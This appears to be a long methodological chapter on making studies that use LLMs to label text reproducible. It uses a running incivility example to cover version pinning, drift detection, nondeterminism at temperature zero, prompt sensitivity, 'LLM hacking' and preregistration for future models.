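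An effect that is absent from current models may have been real in the model first tested, or it may never have been real. Walters and Wilder's result is still true of the model they tested. Another team might have noticed a quirk in twenty answers from a single afternoon, which the same model would not have shown the next day. By 2026 the effect is near zero in both cases, and tests on new models can't tell them apart. Researchers can do so only by rerunning the study on the original version or, if the provider has retired it, by checking the archived answers and any independent test from the time. A test on GPT-6 therefore can't show that "an effect in GPT-4 did not reproduce".

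Authors can prevent part of this confusion by naming the model and date in their claims. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) objects to sentences like "Large language models achieve 68%", which turn a result about one system into a present-tense claim about a changing population. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of an April 2026 PLOS One article that concludes that doctoral students outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. Its methods section shows that all the AI's answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner considers the study well designed and recommends publishing preprints before peer review, while results are still relevant. This shortens the delay, but claims in preprints also need to include the model and date.

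Claims about people usually go out of date more slowly. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* gives students' trust and clinical workflows as examples. The coefficient in the incivility study describes politicians' posts, so a better model in 2027 won't make it outdated, though it may reveal errors in the labels.

### Pinning the version and watching for changes

The incivility team should choose a dated model version and look up its retirement date before labelling anything. The script should store the name of the model it requested, the name of the model that answered, and the date and time of each answer. Facchini's 2025 run lacked a full record of this kind, so Facchini had to compare token counts with the providers' old bills to establish which models had answered, and OpenAI's usage records no longer went back far enough.

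The labeling order matters too. Suppose the model labels 10% of each party's 5,000 posts "uncivil" until an update halfway through the job raises the rate to 14%. If the team labels party A's posts first and party B's second, it will find a gap of four percentage points that doesn't exist. If it labels the posts in random order, both parties end up near 12% and β stays near zero.

Random order also helps detect a change in the model, with no extra labeling. It makes the first 5,000 posts and the last 5,000 comparable samples, so their shares of uncivil posts would rarely differ by more than 1.3 points by chance. A four-point difference would be very unlikely to arise that way.

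To detect smaller changes, the team can rerun a fixed set of probe items throughout the study. The blog post *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes doing this every day with Claude Opus 5.5. When asked 2,336 benchmark questions four times each, the model got about 97% of them always right or always wrong. Such questions are nearly useless for detecting small changes, so the daily test used 78 questions that the model sometimes missed. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten, with no detectable change.

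NinjaHawk also checked how small a change the panel could detect, which is the step most worth copying. Over ten days, it could detect only accuracy changes of about 6.6 points or more. A secret swap to the older Opus 5 would probably have gone unnoticed, because accuracy differed by only 3.8 points, with a standard error of 6.3. Answer length was more revealing than accuracy. Opus 5 used 23% fewer tokens, and setting Opus 5.5 to low reasoning effort cut its tokens by 62%.

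For the incivility study, a suitable panel might have 100 posts that get different labels when the team repeats the request, plus some offensive posts that would reveal a change in the filters. The team could have the model label each post ten times before, during and after the main run, and record the labels, refusals and token counts. The posts don't need gold labels, because the team is comparing the model only with itself.

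### Testing whether two sets of answers match

Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing, as *DiFR* (2025) describes it, compares two sets of answers to the same prompts. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works with closed models. The idea is that if both sets come from the same source, an answer from one set should resemble the answers in the other set as much as it resembles those in its own. The test statistic, called the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

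D = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

For one-word labels, similarity can be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the team sends one borderline post 50 times in March and 50 times in June, and gets "uncivil" 40 times in March and 25 times in June. Counting each answer's match with itself, the average similarity is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 within March, 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 within June, and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 between the months. D is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

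To judge whether 0.18 is large, the team mixes all 100 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 50 and recomputes D, repeating this thousands of times. About 3 in 1,000 random splits give a D of 0.18 or more, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For a whole panel, the team adds up D over all the posts and shuffles the answers within each post. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues measure the similarity of two texts by comparing the characters or tokens at each position.

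A significant result shows that the behavior changed, but not whether the cause was the weights, a filter or a default setting. The baseline also has to include the model's normal inconsistency. Chen and colleagues found that the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when they asked again, so a 3% change in labels between March and June would be weak evidence that the model had changed. Spreading the baseline over several days is safer, because results can shift even within a run. In one of Facchini's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite founders rose from 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations between the first and second halves.

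A team that rents an open-weight model can use a stricter comparison, because it can run its own copy of the model. For each prompt, the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local copy, then ranks the service's answer among the local ones by the probabilities the local model assigns. If both are the same model, the ranks will be spread evenly over many prompts. The test can reveal a replaced, fine-tuned or quantized model (one whose weights the host has rounded to save memory). *API-TAIL* (2026) scores the service's answers directly with the model the service claims to run, without generating local answers.

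These tests are better at catching routine changes than deliberate deception. A host that recognizes the probes can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that providers run models inside secure hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the exact configuration. This would detect far more but is expensive and needs the provider's cooperation.

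When a provider announces a retirement, the team should use the notice period to run the old version and a possible successor on the same posts on the same day. Otherwise, nobody can separate the effect of the new model from other changes in the meantime. The team should also compare more than the main result. When Facchini replaced DeepSeek-V3.1 with its successor a year later, elite founders' advantage in getting funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, but among founders who got funding, their advantage in the amount received fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. A reader who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that most of the bias had gone.

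A team that runs open weights on its own machine can fix the version permanently by storing the files with a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if even one bit does. The team should record a checksum for each weight file, the tokenizer and the settings files, using a standard method such as SHA-256. If the files came from a repository that uses the version control system Git, the methods section should give the commit hash, which Git computes from the contents. A branch name such as "main" points to the developer's latest upload, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that developers can move or delete even the tags that mark a release. The checksum covers only the files, so Michaelov and colleagues also ask authors to report the hardware and software that ran them.

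## Random variation between identical requests

A checksum shows that a team still has the same weights, but the same weights can give one post different labels. If the incivility team sends a borderline post 100 times in an hour without changing anything, it may get "uncivil" 80 times and "civil" 20 times. Part of this variation is deliberate, because the software draws tokens at random. The rest comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic and remains when researchers turn off the random draw.

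### How the software picks a token

The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software divides each score by the temperature T, as *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains, and then turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

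If "civil" and "uncivil" are the only possible answers, the probability of "uncivil" depends only on how far its score is ahead.

| Temperature | Chance of "uncivil" if its score is 2 ahead | Chance of "uncivil" if its score is 0.1 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 54% |
| 0.2 | Over 99.9% | 62% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

A low temperature makes the labels for clear posts consistent, but a borderline post still has a nearly equal chance of getting either label. Another common setting, top-p, limits sampling to the most probable tokens. It doesn't help with borderline posts either, because at a top-p of 0.9, a post with label probabilities of 52% and 48% can still get either label.

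Some APIs also accept a seed, the starting number for the formula that produces the random draws. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws, but it doesn't fix the probabilities. Suppose the software returns "uncivil" whenever a draw between 0 and 1 falls below that label's probability. A draw of 0.530 gives "civil" if the probability is 0.525, but the same draw gives "uncivil" if rounding moves the probability to 0.535.

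An API may not let researchers set the temperature or a seed. A trial request before the main run will show whether it rejects either one. Where researchers can set the temperature, the default differs between providers and may change over time, so *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) advises programmers always to set it explicitly.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Hosted models often give different answers to identical requests, even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab.

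Computers store most numbers with a limited count of significant digits, so the result of a long addition can depend on the order of its steps. Take 0.1 and 10²⁰:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer drops the 0.1 because it doesn't have enough digits to store it alongside the huge number. Rounding can also change the total when the numbers are less extreme. He added the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it produces.

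The result of a matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU) can change with the number of rows computed together. When Horace He computed one row alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the two versions of that row differed. Repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time. Many engineers attribute the variation to the processor's cores, which work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time, but He shows that this is not the cause when a language model runs.

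Servers process requests from many users in batches. With a large batch, each core can do a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and adds the partial results, which changes the order of addition. The order therefore depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. The number of other requests can change the last digits of the numbers computed for an answer, but the text of those requests doesn't affect the answer.

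A tiny difference in scores has no visible effect unless two tokens have nearly equal scores. The model may then pick the other token, and it generates the rest of the answer from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

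A one-word label ends long before the 103rd token, so differences between runs have little chance to build up. The label is more likely to vary if the model writes out its reasoning first, because it then follows a long text that may already differ between runs.

In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) identify expert routing as another source of variation. Many large models consist partly of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. If two experts have nearly equal routing scores, a rounding difference can switch the token from one to the other, and the resulting change in the output may be much larger than the rounding difference. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert handles at once, so tokens from other requests can displace the researcher's.

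### What it takes to get identical answers

The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations this way, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The model tested, Qwen3-235B, uses expert routing, so routing added no randomness of its own in this setup once the arithmetic was stable.

Software that produces identical answers runs more slowly. On one GPU, a much smaller Qwen model produced 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens in 26 seconds with the ordinary software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42. The delay could matter a great deal to a company with millions of users, but at the improved version's speed the incivility team would label 10,000 posts in seven minutes instead of a little over four.

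The lab published its code with an example for vLLM, a widely used open program for running models. At the time, neither vLLM nor its competitor SGLang gave identical answers to identical requests by default. A team can test any program's deterministic mode by sending the same few hundred posts twice, once to an idle server and once to a busy one, and checking that the probabilities agree to the last digit.

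Even a deterministic mode covers only one setup. He notes that a different GPU or software version may return different values, though each will return its own values consistently. A reader who runs the same weights on a different GPU may therefore still get a few different labels. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) describes another partial remedy, computing with 32 bits per number instead of 16. This reduces rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them, and the model needs twice the memory.

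A team that requires identical labels could avoid text generation. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend encoders such as RoBERTa, older language models that researchers train to sort texts into categories. An encoder returns one score per category and gives the same label each time if its environment is fixed. The team would need a set of hand-coded posts to train it.

These remedies are available for a closed model only if the provider adopts them. Coqueret and colleagues conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a proprietary API. One of those colleagues, Vilhuber, had argued in 2024 that LLMs "are not special" when it comes to reproducibility.

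### How much answers vary

Fu and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on a model's probabilities, because these reveal changes too small to alter the text. They ran four open-weight models on four types of GPU, 50 times per setup, and mixed each test question with up to 15 others. Over the 50 runs, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Most of the probabilities they tracked were close to zero and had little room to vary, so the 90% figure is weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

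The variation was concentrated in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. The softmax formula explains why. With two labels, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes the probability p by about

p(1 − p) · δ

If δ is 0.2, a probability of 50% moves by five points and a probability of 99% by only 0.2 points. The choice of model, model size and GPU type made little difference, but larger batches increased the variation.

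Anyone with an open-weight model can find the posts whose labels might change between identical requests by storing the label probabilities from a single run. At temperature zero, a swing of five points can change a label only if the two labels' probabilities are within a few points of each other.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express the leftover randomness as a temperature. Suppose "uncivil" is 0.1 ahead of "civil" on a post, and a server set to temperature zero still returns "civil" in 2% of requests. By the formula above, a server with perfect arithmetic would return "civil" that often at a temperature of about 0.026, so that is the actual server's background temperature for this post. Researchers could use this figure to compare two hosts of the same model.

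*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had eleven LLMs grade the same essays repeatedly at temperatures of 0.7 and zero. Depending on the model, the temperature setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated grades. Only one model gave fully consistent grades at zero. Lowering the temperature is therefore well worth doing, but for some models about half or more of the variation remains.

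Longer tasks leave more room for variation. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models carry out a whole data analysis with two prompting strategies and four temperatures, repeating each combination ten times for a total of 480 attempts. Results varied considerably between runs with the same settings. An analysis involves a series of decisions, such as which cases to exclude, and each decision can change the ones that follow.

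Labelling is usually steadier. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran Gemma 4, an open-weight model, three times on a set of political advertisements. Its F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, were 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. They also discuss a less favorable study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, in which most language models varied more from run to run than a pool of online workers did. Only a Llama model on the researchers' own machine varied less than the workers. The runs took place over several months, so unannounced updates may explain some of the closed models' variation.

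### From unstable labels to an unstable coefficient

Researchers disagree about whether this variation changes a paper's conclusions. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran common finance and accounting tasks 50 times each on three OpenAI models. In their simulations, downstream statistical results stayed "remarkably robust" despite the inconsistent outputs. Kim, also writing about finance, reports that measures from a single run can produce unstable coefficients and spurious significance. Coqueret and colleagues traced the variation from sentiment labels for corporate filings to the regressions that use them, and conclude that researchers should treat an LLM's output as a draw from a distribution instead of a fixed measurement.

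A calculation for the incivility study shows how both sides can be right. Suppose the model labels 200 of each party's 5,000 posts at random, with equal odds of either label, and labels the rest the same way every time. The number of "uncivil" labels among the 200 then varies with a standard deviation of about 7, or 0.14% of the party's posts. β is the difference between two such shares, so its standard deviation from run to run is 0.2 percentage points. With about 10% of posts uncivil, the ordinary standard error of β is 0.6 points, three times as large. Labelling more posts of the same kind shrinks both numbers by the same proportion.

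If β averages 2.5 points, nearly every run gives a significant result, as Wang and Wang would expect. If it averages 1.0, about 19% of runs will, by luck, exceed the 1.18 points needed for significance at the 5% level. In that case, a team that makes five runs and reports the best one has a 65% chance of a "significant" finding. Wang and Wang call this "G-hacking" and consider the risk relatively low in their field. The risk is low for large effects but can be high for effects near the threshold, and a reader who sees only one run can't tell that there were others.

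The calculation also assumes that every post counts equally. In a regression with more variables, a few unusual posts can strongly influence the coefficient. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore warn against inferring a stable β from stable F1 scores. They want researchers to compute β separately for each run and examine the spread.

### Reproducing a distribution

Because a single run is only one draw from the possible results, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera would accept a reproduction that falls within a margin instead of requiring identical output. Authors should run the task several times, report the center and spread of the results, and set the margin around that center, such as two standard deviations, before anyone attempts a reproduction. The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary.

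Suppose the incivility team labels all 10,000 posts five times with the same configuration and runs the regression on each set.

| Run | Party A uncivil | Party B uncivil | β (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 9.9% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 11.8% | 10.0% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 12.1% | 10.1% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 12.2% | 9.9% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 11.9% | 10.1% | 1.8 |

The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the range within two standard deviations of the mean is about 1.6 to 2.4. A reader who reruns the script and gets 1.7 has reproduced the result, but one who gets 0.9 should look for a cause other than chance, such as a new model version or a different parser.

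The paper should also report the ordinary standard error, about 0.6 points here, because it indicates how much β might change with other posts by the same politicians. The 0.21 indicates only how much β changes when the model labels the same posts again.

A band of two standard deviations is a stricter test than it seems when the original team made only five runs, because five runs give a rough estimate of the spread and their mean is also slightly off. If the results follow a normal distribution, a perfectly faithful rerun will fall outside the band about 14% of the time. Widening the band to three standard deviations, here 1.4 to 2.6, reduces this to about 5%. With 20 runs or more, a band of two standard deviations works nearly as well as intended.

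A band based only on spread also favors sloppy studies. If the team's runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, the band would stretch from −2 to 6, and a rerun with the opposite sign could count as a success. Authors can prevent this by also setting a largest acceptable difference in substantive terms, such as half a percentage point, before they see any results.

The same approach works for individual posts, and it is useful there because two runs can produce the same β from quite different labels. With the 400 coin-toss posts described above, any two runs will disagree on about 200 labels, or 2% of all posts. A rerun that disagrees with the original on 8% of posts has not reproduced the labelling, even if β is within the band.

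The team also has to decide which labels go into the main analysis. Wang and Wang found that combining three to five runs greatly improved consistency, and the simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. If the model labels a post "uncivil" with a probability of 80%, a single run gives the other label 20% of the time, but a majority of five runs does so only 6% of the time. Voting can't settle posts that are equally likely to get either label, so those should go to human coders. The team should choose the number of runs and the voting rule in advance. Otherwise, it could try several combinations and keep the one that gives the most attractive β.

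### Stable results can be wrong

Repeating a run reduces only the errors that differ between runs. If a model mistakes sarcasm for incivility, it will probably do so in all five runs, and if party A's politicians are more sarcastic, β will be too high every time. Gemma 4's three F1 scores differed by only 0.002, but all were close to 0.51, a mediocre result.

*LLM Judges as Raters* found the same pattern in essay grading. By the paper's criterion, nine of twelve models were consistent enough after grading an essay once, and the other three after grading it twice. Each model still had its own bias toward harsh or lenient grades, and changing the temperature hardly affected that bias. The paper concludes that grading the same essay again makes a biased estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

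Comparing different models can reveal errors that repeating a request to the same model does not. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different providers score the earnings calls of large US companies on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and political risk. The models' rankings of the calls had an average correlation of only 0.52. Differences between calls that the models agreed on accounted for 34% of the variation in scores. Regression coefficients differed in size, significance and even sign depending on which model produced the scores.

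A team with money for five runs may therefore learn more from three runs of one model and one each of two others than from five runs of a single model. Agreement among models does not prove accuracy, as the reversed sign in Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's incivility data showed.

### When to keep the variation

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to treating determinism as a goal at all. They think engineers took this ideal from classical software, where the same input should always give the same output, and applied it to language models without asking whether it fits. It fits well enough for a stored file of labels, but it does harm in some studies.

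Simulated surveys and experiments are the clearest case in which identical requests need to produce different answers. A researcher who asks one model 200 times for a participant's answer needs the answers to vary, because real participants' answers do. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) simulated 14 psychology and social science studies that a large project had already repeated with people. At low temperatures, the answers varied little or not at all, and the simulations overestimated effect sizes, which researchers usually express relative to the spread of the answers. At high temperatures, more of the answers were unusable. No temperature is guaranteed to match the spread of a human population, so researchers should compare the simulated spread with human data rather than choose a temperature just because its answers look varied.

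Such studies can keep the randomness within each run and still check whether the finding is stable across runs. For example, *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026), which presented simulated chief executives with moral dilemmas, repeated both prompt conditions five times for every executive and compared the regression coefficients across runs.

Variation is also useful in labelling. A post labelled "uncivil" in three runs out of five is probably ambiguous, and the team can pass it to a human coder. A deterministic server would return "uncivil" every time, even if that label were only slightly more likely than the alternative, and the post would look as clear-cut as an open insult.

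Researchers who can read the model's probabilities can get stable labels and still measure uncertainty. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compared these probabilities with the model's actual choices in a simulated study of demand for diapers, with 1,000 runs at each temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model's probability of choosing Pampers had nearly the same mean as its actual choices and varied much less between runs. The incivility team could likewise run its open-weight model deterministically and store the probability of "uncivil" next to each label. This works best when the label is the first thing the model writes. If the model reasons first, the probability applies only to that reasoning, and the team has to repeat the run to find out whether different reasoning would have led to a different label.

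## Choosing, testing and recording prompts and settings

Repeated runs show how much β varies when the team changes nothing. But before the first run, the team made many choices that other researchers might reasonably have made differently. The table lists eight of them for the incivility study.

| Choice | Reasonable options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Three paraphrases of the codebook | 3 |
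| Order of categories | "Civil" first or "uncivil" first | 2 |
| Examples | None, or ten labelled posts | 2 |
| Persona | None, or an expert political scientist | 2 |
| Output format | Label only, or reasoning and then the label | 2 |
| Posts per request | One or ten | 2 |
| Parser | Drop unclear answers, or send them again | 2 |
| Model | Three that did well in a pilot | 3 |

These options allow 576 configurations, not counting different temperatures, but a typical paper reports only one. According to *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), most early research on labelling with LLMs did not explore prompts systematically or develop ways to report how sensitive its results were to the choice of prompt.

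### How much small choices matter

In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on four political science tasks. One task was to judge whether speeches in the European Parliament made the effects of climate change seem near or distant. Telling Llama 3.1 that it was an expert political scientist cut its F1 score on this task from 0.57 to 0.23, while telling it to reason step by step raised the score to 0.64. On another task, judging the tone of economic news, step-by-step reasoning cut DeepSeek R1's score from 0.71 to 0.47. Labelled examples raised DeepSeek R1's score but lowered the scores of the two models that did best without them. A technique that works for one model and task therefore can't be relied on to work for another.

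The average effect of changing a prompt can be small. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 64 prompt variants and found that explicit classification rules helped most, raising agreement with human labels by about three percentage points. Labels generally varied more between prompts on texts that the human coders had also disagreed about. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues report much larger effects in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), with minor design choices shifting results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

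The number of texts in each request can affect the results, but it is easy to overlook. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) argues against classifying one text at a time, so many teams will be tempted to send texts in batches. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written. Presumably none were, since the reviews predate public LLMs. The model flagged none when each request contained one review, but 11–13% when each contained ten.

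A model can give identical answers in repeated runs and still answer differently when the prompt is slightly reworded. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a table of gene statistics and asked for the top 20 genes, using two similar prompts. Each model was almost perfectly consistent from run to run. But the overlap between the two prompts' lists (genes on both lists as a share of all genes on either) was 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.

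Riasat's prompts differed slightly in whether they stressed statistical significance or the size of the effect, so Gemini may partly have been following instructions. The incivility team also has to watch for wording changes that alter what the model is asked to do. A post can be disrespectful without containing an insult, so "insulting" and "disrespectful" are not interchangeable. The team should take its definition from the codebook and vary only the wording around it. Results from a prompt with another definition belong in a separate analysis because that prompt measures another concept.

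### Trying twenty configurations and reporting one

Researchers p-hack when they try one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant, then report only that one. Trying prompts until β is significant works the same way. Suppose the parties are equally uncivil, and each configuration has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference anyway. If a team tries 20 independent configurations, the chance that at least one is significant is

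1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real configurations aren't independent, because they all label the same posts and LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. When at least one of two LLM configurations mislabeled a post in Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's incivility data, both mislabeled it 52% of the time on average. With independent errors it would have been about 13%. This overlap makes it harder to find a configuration that gives the desired result.

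But the 5% is also unrealistic in the other direction, because it assumes that the model mislabels both parties' posts equally often. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing an error profile. If a model tends to mislabel one party's style as incivility, it can produce a significant gap far more than 5% of the time, and labelling more posts makes this worse. The arithmetic doesn't show which of the two problems matters more.

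### LLM hacking

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, with texts ranging from party manifestos to tweets. They had 18 models label the texts at temperature zero, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each set of LLM labels.

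They speak of LLM hacking whenever the choice of configuration leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it. Let φ be a configuration, Φ the set of all reasonable configurations, θ* the true conclusion and θ̂(φ) the conclusion from the labels that φ produces. They define three quantities:

- LLM hacking: L(φ) = 1 if θ̂(φ) ≠ θ*, and 0 otherwise.
- Risk: the average of L(φ) over Φ, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable configuration gives a wrong conclusion.
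- Feasibility: F(θ′) = 1 if at least one φ in Φ gives the particular wrong conclusion θ′, and 0 otherwise.

In the experiment, θ* is the conclusion from the human labels. The risk combines three error rates:

risk = (false positives + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2

The false-positive rate covers hypotheses for which the human labels show no significant difference, and the other two rates cover hypotheses for which the human labels do show one. Dividing by two therefore gives both groups equal weight. The table shows the rates for four of the models and for labels assigned at random.

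| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30% | 34% | 6% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The smallest models did so about half the time, hardly better than random labels. The risk depended on the task, ranging from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology. The risk was highest for results close to the significance threshold, where error rates approached 70%. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant effect in the right direction, the size of the effect was off by 41% on average.

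In these figures, the human result counts as the truth, although it is also an estimate. If a difference has a p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's, the study counts an error, even though the two results barely differ. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stay largely stable when they allow for this uncertainty.

The rates above apply to researchers who pick one configuration in good faith. A researcher who tries many configurations in search of a particular answer can usually find one that produces it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a true difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive. For hypotheses with a true difference, at least one combination hid the effect in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

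In their abstract, Baumann and colleagues attribute this to "just a handful of prompt paraphrases", which understates how many combinations they searched. The figures come from choosing among 90 to 126 combinations of model and prompt per task. The 18 models included tiny ones that a careful reviewer would question. Even with only the seven best models, which nobody would have objected to at the time, false positives were possible for 69.7% of hypotheses and missed effects for 68.1%.

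The same figures show that errors are far from independent across configurations. The seven best models had an average false-positive rate of 27%. At that rate, 35 independent tries would almost certainly include a false positive, yet about 30% of the hypotheses without a true difference produced none under any combination. The false positives cluster on certain hypotheses, and a researcher can't tell in advance which ones.

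### Why prompts explain so little of the risk

Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt engineering accounts for less than 1% of the explained variance in LLM hacking. This seems hard to reconcile with how easily changing the prompt can change a conclusion.

If each of ten prompts gives the wrong conclusion for exactly one of ten hypotheses, and a different one each time, every prompt has a 10% risk of error. Knowing which prompt a team used therefore doesn't help predict whether its conclusion is wrong. But manipulation is feasible for all ten hypotheses, because risk is an average over configurations, while feasibility requires only one configuration that gives the wrong conclusion.

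The 1% also covers only whether the prompt contained examples and whether it was detailed or brief, not the choice of words. The analysis holds the F1 score constant, so if a better prompt makes the labels more accurate, the benefit counts towards accuracy instead. All the predictors together explain only 15.4% of the variance. A team still needs to write a good prompt, but these findings mean that a well-written prompt is no evidence that the team didn't choose it for its β.

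### Newer models and a stricter kind of preregistration

The models in that study are now old, but Thomas and colleagues tested 20 newer ones, released between August 2025 and May 2026, on two tasks with no true effect. One used the set of peer reviews from 2020. In the other, the models compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should have fewer about half the time. Each model ran under eleven configurations, some of them deliberately slanted.

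On the reviews, 23 of the 197 usable combinations of model and configuration labeled at least 3% of the texts AI-written. Encouragingly, the newest model, Claude Opus 4.8, never did. These results aren't comparable with Baumann and colleagues' rates, because ours measure a single share and theirs concern a difference between groups. If a slanted prompt makes a model label more posts from both parties equally as uncivil, the overall share changes but β hardly moves.

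Researchers preregister a study by publishing a time-stamped plan before they collect the data, so they can't adjust the plan to the results. This doesn't work for the incivility study, because the posts and the model already exist, and nobody can tell whether the team tried 50 configurations before registering one. Thomas and colleagues propose registering the whole configuration together with a rule for which future models are eligible, then running the study on the first eligible model released. In the period studied, the median wait for an eligible model was about ten days.

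In tests by Thomas and colleagues, 73.9% of the successful manipulations on the reviews and 72.7% of those on the diaries failed on the next model. The diary figure is weaker evidence than it looks because they counted a manipulation as successful if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 cases, although statistical significance requires 59. Tossing a coin gives 53 or more about 31% of the time, so a manipulation that succeeded by luck would fail about 69% of the time on any retest. The protocol protects readers from lucky results, but the diary test can't show whether a prompt that really biases one model will bias the next.

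The drawback for the incivility team is having to commit to a model it hasn't seen. The registered rule can require a minimum accuracy on hand-coded posts, so that the team isn't bound to a model that codes them badly. The team could also keep its open-weight model and register the configuration before the politicians have written the posts, for example by committing in March to analyze posts from April to June.

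### A prompt for the incivility study

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's standard script reduces arbitrary differences between prompts by fixing what they contain and in what order. It also has room for a role at the start, and for labelled examples and earlier labels at the end. Filled in for the incivility study, without examples, it might read:

```
Role: You are a research assistant coding political posts
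for a study of incivility.

Task: You are classifying social media posts by elected
politicians. Assign each post to one of two categories.
You are identifying personal disrespect. Attend to the choice
of words and to their target. Ignore whether the post is true
and whether you agree with it.

A post counts as uncivil if its author insults, mocks or demeans a person or group; otherwise it is civil. Signs of an uncivil post include name-calling, slurs and ridicule of someone's looks or intelligence, while harsh criticism of a law, vote or policy counts against that label. Signs of a civil post include information, thanks, argument and criticism of what someone did, while contempt for who someone is counts against that label.

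Boundary case:
Does the author repeat another person's insult?
  If the author endorses it: Uncivil.
  If the author reports or condemns it: Civil.

Output format: Respond with a JSON object only.
{"label": "<civil|uncivil>", "confidence": "<high|medium|low>"}

Post: [text of the post]
```

The request leaves out the author's name and party because the model could use them as clues. The text itself may still reveal the party.

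Some lines in this prompt have political consequences. If party A's politicians insult their opponents while party B's attack policies in equally fierce language, the prompt's definition of civility will make party A look less civil. This happens even when every label is correct, which is a reason to settle the definition before anyone has seen a result.

### From the first draft to the reported spread

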